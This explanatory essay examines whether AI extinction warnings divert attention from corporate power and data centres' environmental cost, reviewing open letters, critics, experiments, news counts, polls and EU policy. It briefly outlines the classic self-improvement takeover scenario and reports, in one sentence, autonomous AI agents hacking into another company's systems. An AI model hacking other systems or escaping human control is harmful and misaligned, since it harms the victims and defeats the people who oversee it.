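# Is the focus on AI existential risk a smokescreen for corporate power and climate impact?

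## What does the smokescreen claim say, and who makes it?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its own future. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) traces the classic argument for this risk to the mathematician I. J. Good, writing in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in 2014. According to this argument, AI systems would become able to improve themselves, and each round of improvement would speed up the next until the process produced superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people at nearly everything. Such a system would then act on goals that its makers did not intend, and people would be unable to stop it. In other versions, the danger comes from people misusing AI, such as a terrorist group that uses it to make a pathogen or a government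 that uses it to make its own rule permanent.

Critics have long argued that warnings about existential risk from AI draw attention away from harms that AI already causes or contributes to, such as discrimination, surveillance, pollution and lost livelihoods. Many now also make the smokescreen claim, which is that these warnings shield the companies building AI by obscuring their market power and the environmental impact of their data centres, and by helping them get laws that suit them.

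Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models of their time, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google. They mostly sell closed models, which customers can use only through the owner's service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released one called Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes the policy fight around such models as a fight over who may build, copy and distribute AI. An incumbent is a company already strong in a market, and it gains when entry becomes harder for others. A safety rule that burdens open-weight releases could therefore help incumbents, whatever its sponsors intended.

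### The two statements of 2023

Most of the present quarrel goes back to the spring of 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it did not want a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market. The letter's demands also went well beyond extinction, and included new regulators, liability for harm that AI causes, watermarks to identify synthetic media, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The signatories wrote that decisions about powerful AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

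Two months later the unelected tech leaders signed a warning themselves. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed by the time The Nation dismissed the idea of an existential threat, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

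Those three executives' signatures gave the smokescreen claim its force, since people who profit from a technology seldom say that it might kill everyone. But the list of signatories does not look like an industry front. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed, while Meta's leaders did not, as the Center pointed out in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist, also signed, and neither had any obvious reason to draw attention away from climate. In the same press release, the Center called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel from AI, which the one-sentence statement did not mention.

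### How the charge grew

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, made the complaint before either text appeared, in her 2016 New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings from Elon Musk, Bostrom and others had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, but that "this hand-wringing is a distraction" from real problems, above all the sexism and racism that developers were building into their algorithms. In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, Crawford observed that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom an "artificially intelligent apex predator" was perhaps the biggest threat, while people who already faced bias had more immediate dangers to fear. Her argument was about whose problems get attention, and a reader could accept it without believing that any company had planned the distraction.

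Corporate power became central to the claim in March 2023. The first reference in the pause letter was to a 2021 critique of large language models known as "Stochastic Parrots". Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's sensible proposals, such as watermarking. They named three harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued, as later critics would, that talk of "powerful digital minds" assigns agency to the machine and draws attention away from the people who built and sold it.

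Gebru and colleagues went too far in complaining that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms". The signatories had asked whether machines should flood information channels with "propaganda and untruth", and the watermarks that Gebru and colleagues endorsed were a remedy for that. But the complaint was right about the treatment of workers and the taking of data, neither of which the letter addresses.

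Within hours of the extinction statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a sharper version of the claim in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that the industry leaders who signed were the people best placed to use AI to gather wealth and power, and that the regulations those leaders had proposed "would further cement their power". They also pointed out that the statement omits climate change. In their view, signatories who thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres at once, and if they thought the danger was further off, more urgent harms should come first. An intermediate position is that the danger is some years away and the defences take years to build, but the argument has remained popular because so few of the executives who gave the warning have stopped building AI.

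Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, extended the claim to the environment. Writing in Undark in 2023, he accepted that most signatories were sincere but thought the warning cost them very little. He argued that fixing biased systems, surveillance, displaced labour and growing energy use takes staff and money, whereas action on extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops and a few donations. He also wrote that "doomsaying is great marketing", because a product that could end the world must be powerful.

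By December 2025 the claim had appeared in academic work. *Humanity in the Age of AI*, following the technology critics Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, treats existential risk as primarily an "ideological distraction". One of its reasons is that nobody had yet observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or lethal misalignment in AI. That reason has since become much less convincing. Even Barrett (2026), who firmly believes the smokescreen claim, recounts in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* how swarms of autonomous agents made by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems in July 2026.

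### The revival of August and September 2026

*The AI distraction machine* (Mulgan, 2026) opened the latest round of the debate on 20 August with the most systematic account of the smokescreen claim so far. Mulgan argues that technology leaders must describe AI as transformative to raise capital, but if it is even partly as transformative as they claim, private companies look like poor guardians of it. He says they escape this contradiction with seven tactics: distract, amplify, mystify, feint, co-opt, threaten and block. Talk of extinction is an example of "amplify". In his account, it fills the media with stories about the end of humanity while journalists and politicians neglect facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright.

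Mulgan calls these "deliberate strategies" but offers little evidence that they were deliberate. His main example under "amplify" is an open letter that followed a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, after which, he says, nobody acted. That is a fair complaint, but inaction doesn't show intent, and the people at the meeting included academics such as Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark as well as businessmen. Another of his examples, Mark Zuckerberg, runs Meta, whose leaders did not sign the 2023 statement.

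Then, in early September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026) reports that his posts drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed at Anthropic, put the odds that AI kills all humans within a decade at 10 percent.

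Stoller, a writer on monopoly, wrote that executives had "engineered a slow-motion panic" just as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public and while the AI companies, probably unprofitable, faced cheap open-weight competition from China. He grants that the technology is improving and that dangerous events have occurred, but he objects to letting its builders write the rules. He prefers liability law, which, as Sirota (2026) summarises the argument, has limited the risks of new technologies before. The share sale did follow, on 19 November, as the Associated Press reported. But Coxon fits the theory poorly, because a company staging a panic to lift its share price would be unlikely to choose a departing employee who called it irresponsible.

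*Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) appeared a few days later, after Altman, Amodei and Musk had all urged a slowdown in AI development. Lennard declines to guess what executives believe, but argues that talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient" way to avoid known harms either way, and she points to data centres and AI in war. She does hint at a motive when she calls the timing "suspicious", because the warnings came as opposition to data centres was spreading across party lines. But if opposition was growing while the warnings multiplied, that suggests they weren't distracting people much. Barrett also calls the warnings misdirection, yet he describes a meeting in suburban New Jersey where his neighbours questioned their representative about both "resource-guzzling data centers" and self-improving machines, though one meeting proves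 nothing about the wider public.

### Who makes it, and what they want

Nearly everyone quoted so far is a critic of corporate power and wants governments to constrain AI companies more tightly. The AI Now Institute, a research group with similar views, adds that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Bode (2026) blames the press more than the companies. He argues in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that the press's obsession with doomsday overshadows the collapse of the regulators who should protect the public.

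Opponents of AI regulation use some of the same arguments to reach the opposite conclusion. A columnist in The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* calls doom-laden films about AI an "unhelpful distraction" from threats to civil rights, and objects to more red tape because it favours incumbents with compliance departments over start-ups. The proposed remedies can also overlap. Stoller wants liability because he thinks it would bind the companies, while Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, complains that the investor Joe Lonsdale, with help from David Sacks, has been presenting liability as a reason to do without regulation.

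Business rivals of the companies that warn about extinction have a commercial reason to discredit the warnings, and this motive is often hard to separate from principle. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the pause letter promoted a narrative that benefited the institute's supporters. By then she worked for Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, but she had also run research on ethical AI at Google, so her view can be explained without her employer's interests. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, co-wrote an essay against making extinction a priority, while the head of Google's AI laboratory signed the statement that the essay criticised.

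Rivals can also gain from warning about AI. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argued in March 2023 that a halt on anything above GPT-4 would hold back OpenAI in particular and give other companies time to catch up. Musk signed the open letter calling for the pause, his foundation was a major donor to the institute behind it, and he launched his own AI company within months. People on every side of this debate have interests at stake, so an interest is a better reason to check an argument than to dismiss it.

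### Five claims to test

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), which aims to reconcile the two camps, gives the fullest list of what companies stand to gain from talk of existential risk. It says such talk makes the product look impressive, helps with recruitment and encourages investment. It also lets executives dominate the debate about regulation, encourages red tape that smaller competitors cannot afford, and allows a company to call for regulation of future systems while escaping regulation of the software it sells today. The paper adds that media companies benefit from the drama, and that academics and campaigners with no stake in the industry may unintentionally promote its interests.

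It is a list of arguments, though, collected mostly from other critics, and it has no column for costs. Frightened voters may demand tougher laws than a company would like. Bristow and colleagues themselves include, among the questions on which people disagree, whether AI companies benefit from this talk at all. Their advice was to test contentious claims empirically where possible. For that the smokescreen claim has to come apart, because it bundles five assertions:

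1. The warnings crowd out other concerns. In its testable form this is the distraction hypothesis, that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, supply the reasoning: governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about. It could also go the other way, if alarm about one danger makes people more alert to the rest.
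2. The warnings hide market power. This requires market concentration, meaning that a few firms hold most of the sales or the essential inputs, and it requires that the public or regulators overlooked it because they were looking at extinction.
3. The warnings hide environmental cost. Here too there are two things to establish, the size of the footprint and the failure to notice it.
4. The warnings win rules that favour incumbents. Critics call this regulatory capture, the bending of rules or regulators towards the interests of the industry they are meant to govern. Licences and audits that a large company can easily afford may stop a small one, and limits on open-weight models may remove a cheap alternative.
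5. The warnings are insincere, or serve as advertising. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, for instance, sets an essay by Amodei on the dangers of AI beside the $30 billion that Anthropic raised 17 days later.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. Companies might win a helpful law while public anger about data centres rises, and an executive can sincerely believe a warning that also helps sell the product. Whether the warnings are true doesn't settle the matter either. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) says he used to agree with people who called AI a con, but changed his mind because those who warned about it had a better forecasting record. If he is right about the danger, it is much harder to call the subject a waste of attention, but it could still draw attention away from something else.

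### By intent or by effect

Critics who use the word "distraction" can be making two different accusations. Mulgan and Stoller allege a smokescreen by intent, meaning that people give the warnings in order to hide something or win an advantage. Calo and Lennard mostly allege a smokescreen by effect, meaning that the warnings conceal or distort things, regardless of what the people giving them intend. Richards and colleagues say explicitly that most of the researchers raising the alarm are probably sincere and have not thought through the consequences. A critic can also believe that the companies are sincere and still be deeply hostile to them, as Karpf (2026) is in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*. He insists that the warnings are not just marketing hype, that the people who give them really do expect a superintelligence that might end humanity, and that nobody else should therefore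 believe them.

To establish intent, an accuser needs evidence about decisions: internal messages, testimony from people who were present, or a company's private lobbying against the rules it requests in public. The timing of warnings is weaker evidence than it looks, because frontier developers raise money so often that almost any warning will fall within a few weeks of a funding round. A proper test would be whether warnings cluster more around fundraising than around new and alarming capabilities.

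Showing that the warnings draw attention away from other harms requires a comparison with what would have happened without them. Experimenters can approximate this by showing a warning to some people, chosen at random, and then asking everyone in the study how much they care about bias or pollution. For governments and funders, the only evidence is the record of budgets, laws and news coverage before and after 2023, which is harder to interpret because much else was changing at the same time. Proof that a company benefited from the warnings would settle neither accusation, and a warning that benefits a company can still be true.

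Some of what critics describe is opportunism, which falls between the two. In AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril compares AI executives with tobacco executives but doubts that they made a plan in a secret meeting. He thinks it more likely that they saw how useful the idea was. Since opportunism of this kind leaves no founding memo, the evidence is in which bills an executive supported and which he fought once lawmakers were listening.

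## Does talk of extinction make the public care less about other harms?

Researchers can test the distraction hypothesis more directly than the rest of the smokescreen claim, because they can ask people what worries them. Critics tend to state the hypothesis as a single assertion, though it takes several steps to reach. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs those steps as an argument with two premises, based on statements by critics, including a 2023 editorial in *Nature* and remarks by Timnit Gebru. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that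 these effects, if they exist, distract from the harms AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. They accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think the arrival of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the fear. They also doubt that a company would frighten the public to avoid regulation, since a frightened public usually wants more of it. Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so at least one of them is not neutral. The bigger weakness is that much of their evidence consists of a few laws and corporate announcements.

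Most of those effects concern companies and governments. The argument about the public is simpler, and it has four premises:

1. People, and the news media they rely on, have limited attention.
2. Existential risk takes a share of it.
3. Without talk of existential risk, that share would go to present harms.
4. Present harms deserve it more.

No survey can settle whether present harms deserve public attention more than existential risk does. The Nature editors thought they did, and called narratives about existential risk unconstructive "fearmongering", a passage that *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public weighs risks, uses as an example. The obvious objection is that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of eight billion deaths amounts, on average, to eight million deaths. A critic's best reply is that the one in a thousand is a guess, whereas a wrongful arrest after a faulty facial-recognition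 match is a fact with a known remedy, so an hour of public attention may achieve more there. The strength of that reply depends on how likely the catastrophe is. *Attention on existential risk from AI* (Grunewald, 2023) reports indicators that mostly suggest present harms have not lost attention. It concludes that people who agreed on the size of the risks would have nothing left to dispute about distraction. That is true of whether a shift in attention would be bad, but whether any shift occurs is a separate question, on which there is evidence.

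### Worry and attention

The premise of limited attention rests on what psychologists call the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis. It holds that people have a limited emotional capacity for worry, so more concern about one threat means less about others. The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers an unusually good chance to test whether worry about a new threat reduces worry about climate change.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the UK in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people rated climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, how serious it was for them and their families, the average rating fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. But the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent before the pandemic to 0.064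 percent during it. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, similarly found that as worry about COVID-19 rose in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not.

Other results fit the original hypothesis better. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) reports that tweets about the climate expressed less fear when COVID-19 surged, though this association weakened in 2021 and again in 2022. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* compares surveys from before and during the pandemic, and finds that people in the later survey considered air pollution less dangerous to health. But the two surveys had different respondents, and the first was done face to face and the second online, so the comparison is much less reliable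 than one that follows the same people.

On balance, people's attention seems more limited than their capacity for worry. Critics can still argue that extinction warnings crowd other harms out of news coverage and conversation. They have much less reason to say that someone who starts to fear superintelligence will stop caring about surveillance. If a pandemic barely changed concern about the climate, a few open letters about AI were unlikely to do more.

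### How much attention extinction gets

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the broadest count of news coverage. It draws on English-language articles that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out 16,312 articles that reported some harm or risk from AI and to sort the harms into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

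| Kind of harm | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (chiefly economic harm and deception) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (chiefly privacy and discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Corporate power is missing from the table because GPT-4o was bad at spotting it. The model recognised only about a quarter of the items that human coders had filed under structure and power, so the researchers dropped that category from the full count. Their hand-coded sample of 1,060 summaries gives some idea of the scale: 38 concerned existential risk, 22 concerned power and 18 the environment, against 140 on economic harm. The figure for existential risk is probably a little high. Measured against the human coders, GPT-4o caught 36 of the 38 existential items, but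 about one in four of those it labelled existential belonged elsewhere. (The definition of existential threats in the researchers' printed instructions to the model also seems to be a copy of the one for fairness.)

Journalists covered some other harms more than extinction. Privacy and discrimination each appeared in about 13 percent of the articles, nearly twice the share for existential risk. But corporate power and the environment, the two subjects at the centre of the smokescreen claim, hardly appeared, which gives the claim some support. Existential risk got almost four times as much coverage as environmental damage. If every article on extinction had dealt with the environment instead, that subject's share would have risen from 2 percent to 9.

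However, there is little reason to think editors would have made that swap. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk more than left-leaning ones did (9.1 percent of articles against 6.8) and the environment less (0.7 percent against 2.4), which looks more like a result of each newsroom's politics than of one story displacing another. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found a similar divide in American reporting on the failures of AI systems. Right-leaning outlets wrote about human extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. That study puts socioeconomic and environmental harms into one category, which appeared in 37.3 percent of the American articles, so its figures do not show how often either kind of harm was covered.

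Both counts stop in October 2024, well before the arguments of 2026, and both leave out most articles behind paywalls. They also give a front-page warning from a famous executive the same weight as a paragraph on page 20, so a critic can reasonably say that they understate how prominent extinction was. Each gives a single total for almost three years, which cannot show whether coverage of one subject fell as coverage of another rose. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) does examine change over time, and finds that warning language became much more common in stories about AI after ChatGPT's release. But the stories often mentioned "AI risks" without naming any, so a reader could attach the alarm to extinction, to job losses or to nothing in particular.

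### Extinction as a campaign message

A subject can also get plenty of coverage without interesting the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, point out that people rarely searched the web for "AI extinction", even after the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British government's 2023 AI safety summit. Searches for "AI regulation" also stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

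Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand action on AI risk, including extinction, and they ran a survey to learn which messages would help. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States about 18 messages they had written, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), forces people to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can rate everything as important.

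Jobs ranked as the most persuasive theme and children came second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth of six. Each theme had only three messages, so wording could strongly affect the results. One unpopular line about AI as a therapist lowered the average for mental health. The ranking also doesn't show how persuasive each theme was in absolute terms, so the lowest-ranked theme may still persuade some people. The researchers' explanations, such as a tendency to avoid reminders of death, come from older psychology, and the survey did not test them. Still, campaigners who care about extinction had no obvious reason to want that theme to lose.

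On this evidence, extinction interests Americans less than jobs or children's safety do, so a company that wanted to distract them from those issues would be foolish to talk about extinction. A critic might answer that a subject that fills the news without moving people to contact their representatives is just what a company needs. That is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with the charge that executives engineered a public panic. It also means that the alleged harm is to how editors and officials spend their time, rather than to what ordinary people care about.

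None of the 18 messages dealt with the environment or corporate power, so the survey doesn't show whether a message about data centres and electricity bills would be more popular than one about extinction. The closest theme, inequality, was also unpopular, which at least suggests that economic power can be hard to campaign on even when talk of extinction isn't distracting from it.

### The headline experiments

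The remaining premise is that the attention now given to extinction would otherwise go to present harms. This treats the two concerns as substitutes, but they could be complements, with concern about one increasing concern about the other. Someone who reads that AI companies might lose control of their systems may come to trust those companies less, and then listen more readily to complaints about biased software or a new data centre. Swoboda and colleagues lean towards this view, though they concede some trade-offs. For instance, people focused on present harms may prioritise removing bias from training data, while those focused on extinction may consider it useless.

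*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the main experiments on this question. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online studies with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

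Each study had four groups. One saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. Another saw five about AI's immediate dangers to society, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. Across the studies the researchers recorded 19 outcomes, from feelings about AI to willingness to sign a petition, but they used only three to judge the distraction hypothesis. "Capability" was how likely people thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" was how likely they thought the problem was to occur within ten years, and "impact" was how significant they thought it would be if it did. The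 first study measured capability, the second measured likelihood and impact separately because the original question had not clearly distinguished them, and the third repeated all three measures.

The table shows the effects of the existential headlines. The adjusted P value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

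| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
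| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven results on present harms were also increases, as we would expect if the two concerns reinforced each other, but only the one from the first study is statistically solid.

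The exception came in the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The third study did not replicate it. That study should be less noisy, because it was larger and its participants rated every statement about present harms instead of one chosen at random. Its published figures give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which leaves room for a slight fall but not a large one. However, half of the people in the second study were British and everyone in the third was American, and nobody has ruled out that this affected the results.

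The title's "do not distract" is therefore a little too strong. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write, accurately, that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was more careful still in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

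The other main result, that people are much more concerned about present harms than about extinction, also needs careful interpretation. In every group, participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones and AI as more capable of causing them, as expected for harms that are already happening. But they rated the impact of the two about equally.

### What five headlines can show

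Because the groups differed only in what they read, the experiments can establish cause and effect, which no poll can. They show that a frightening headline about extinction doesn't immediately make readers forget about bias and job losses. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of several years of news.

One limitation is that reading five headlines takes only a minute or two, and small effects might fade by evening or build up over hundreds of repetitions. Longer exposure can move opinion further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and discussion at Harvard, after which the audience's median estimate of the risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 percent. The attendees had chosen to come and were already far more worried than most people. The shift was smallest among those who knew the subject best. Familiarity may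 also have mattered in the Zurich experiments, because by 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of extinction warnings. If familiarity dulls the effect, headlines in 2024 would have changed minds less, in either direction, than the first warnings did in 2023.

A second difficulty is that the extinction headlines didn't displace any other news, because the control group read no headlines. The comparison therefore shows whether fear spills over from one subject to another, but on a real front page a story about extinction takes space from some other story. A test of that effect would compare people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms, and ask what the first group failed to learn. It would also have to measure attention, which the pandemic studies found to be more limited than worry. The experiment's measures of capability, likelihood and impact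 are all closer to worry. Two other outcomes on the researchers' list, a ranking of risks and the importance of other social issues, come closer to a forced choice, but their short article reports no effects for them.

The present harms in the article include bias, misinformation and job losses, but not corporate power or pollution. People who read about extinction might well keep worrying about their jobs but think less about who owns the data centres, and these experiments could not detect that change.

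*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is about right that the experiments are evidence against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals from other harms, but leave open how it affects institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

### The polls of 2026

Since those experiments, fear of extinction has become much more common, at least among American liberals. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives worried that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the 2026 figures at 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

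Fear of extinction does not seem to have driven out other worries about AI in 2026. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of the same poll that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found worry about jobs in both parties, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found concern that AI would take jobs, and a wish to slow its development but not stop it. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that young adults drove a rise in concern about AI's effects on education and on the environment, which is one of the two subjects that the extinction warnings supposedly hide.

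Political groups show a similar pattern. Fear of extinction grew among liberals and did not change among conservatives. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats call the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. If fear of extinction displaced other concerns, we would expect the left to have become more relaxed about AI in general.

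All this counts against the strong version of the distraction hypothesis, in which talk of extinction makes people worry less about present harms. It does not rule out a weaker version, in which that worry grows more slowly than it otherwise would have. Suppose that a year of news about data centres alone would have raised the share of people worried about their pollution from 30 to 50 percent, but talk of extinction held it to 45. A pollster would see worry about pollution and extinction rise together, but could not detect the missing five points. Other events can easily raise both worries at once. In 2026, AI spread into more workplaces, agents broke into other companies' systems, and the news covered AI far more.

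Comparing individuals has the same problem. People who fear extinction may also fear pollution simply because they are more anxious than others or trust companies less. Pollsters normally ask about each worry separately, so a respondent can be very concerned about all of them. In the MaxDiff survey, where people had to choose, they tended to choose other worries over extinction. The increases may also have come from different people, since YouGov found its rise among liberals and Pew among the young.

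Sisco and colleagues found that worry about COVID-19 and worry about climate change rose together during the pandemic, and people's belief that the two were connected did not fully explain it. But attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, which the researchers could see only because they had measured attention separately from worry. Nobody has published an equivalent study for AI, though the events of 2026 would allow one. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September brought the risk of extinction to a huge audience within days, and its timing was unrelated to any power station or planning dispute. A researcher with daily figures for news coverage, web searches and opinion could check whether attention to data centres and market power fell in the following week, and whether worry about them fell too.

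## Has talk of extinction changed what governments and funders do?

Talk of extinction could distract officials even if the public stays just as worried about AI's other harms. Parliamentary time, ministry staff who understand AI, and foundation money are all limited. A few people also decide what many others work on. When a prime minister makes losing control of AI the subject of a summit, civil servants, academics and lobbyists spend months preparing for it, whatever voters would have preferred. But a minister alarmed by AI may hire more experts, who then have time to work on problems such as biased software too.

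### The tobacco comparison and Europe's AI Act

In an April 2026 essay for AlgorithmWatch, Nicolas Kayser-Bril makes an unusually specific case that the warnings changed policy. He starts in December 1953, when the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, afraid that research on the dangers of smoking would bring regulation. They called for further studies rather than disputing the science head-on, and other industries copied them. He argues that AI executives do the reverse. They talk up enormous harms that have not happened yet, which makes documented harms look small, and present themselves as the only people able to control the danger. Even the nuclear industry, he points out, always played down the risk of catastrophe.

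Kayser-Bril says this worked on the European Union. Until a few years ago, he says, officials who wrote about AI risks meant proven ones, and documents from the American government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list the collapse of society among them. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

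He is right that official language changed, though less abruptly than he suggests. A White House report of October 2016 on the future of AI mentioned the fear that superintelligent machines might drive humans to extinction, but concluded that this should have little effect on current policy. It was still a real change when the head of the Commission called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority seven years later.

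The last step in his argument is much weaker. The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, with bans on a few practices and strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. In the speech that Kayser-Bril criticises, von der Leyen urged the European Parliament and the member states to adopt it as soon as possible. France, Germany and Italy made the main attempt to weaken it that autumn. They wanted the makers of large general-purpose models to regulate themselves, partly to protect European start-ups that were lobbying for this. They only partly succeeded. The text that negotiators agreed in December 2023 kept the proposal's high-risk rules and added binding duties for the makers of general-purpose models.

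The Commission did propose loosening the Act, but not until November 2025, more than two years after the speech. It wanted to delay the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, citing late technical standards and the competitiveness of European companies. Member states had still not agreed on the changes in spring 2026, according to *Government control of AI has begun*, an issue of Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy.

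The duties that the Commission wanted to postpone protect people from present harms, while those for general-purpose models had already taken effect, which gives Kayser-Bril some support. But if fear of extinction had caused the retreat, we would expect the retreat to have come when that fear was most prominent in Brussels. It came instead when European leaders were preoccupied with falling behind the United States and China.

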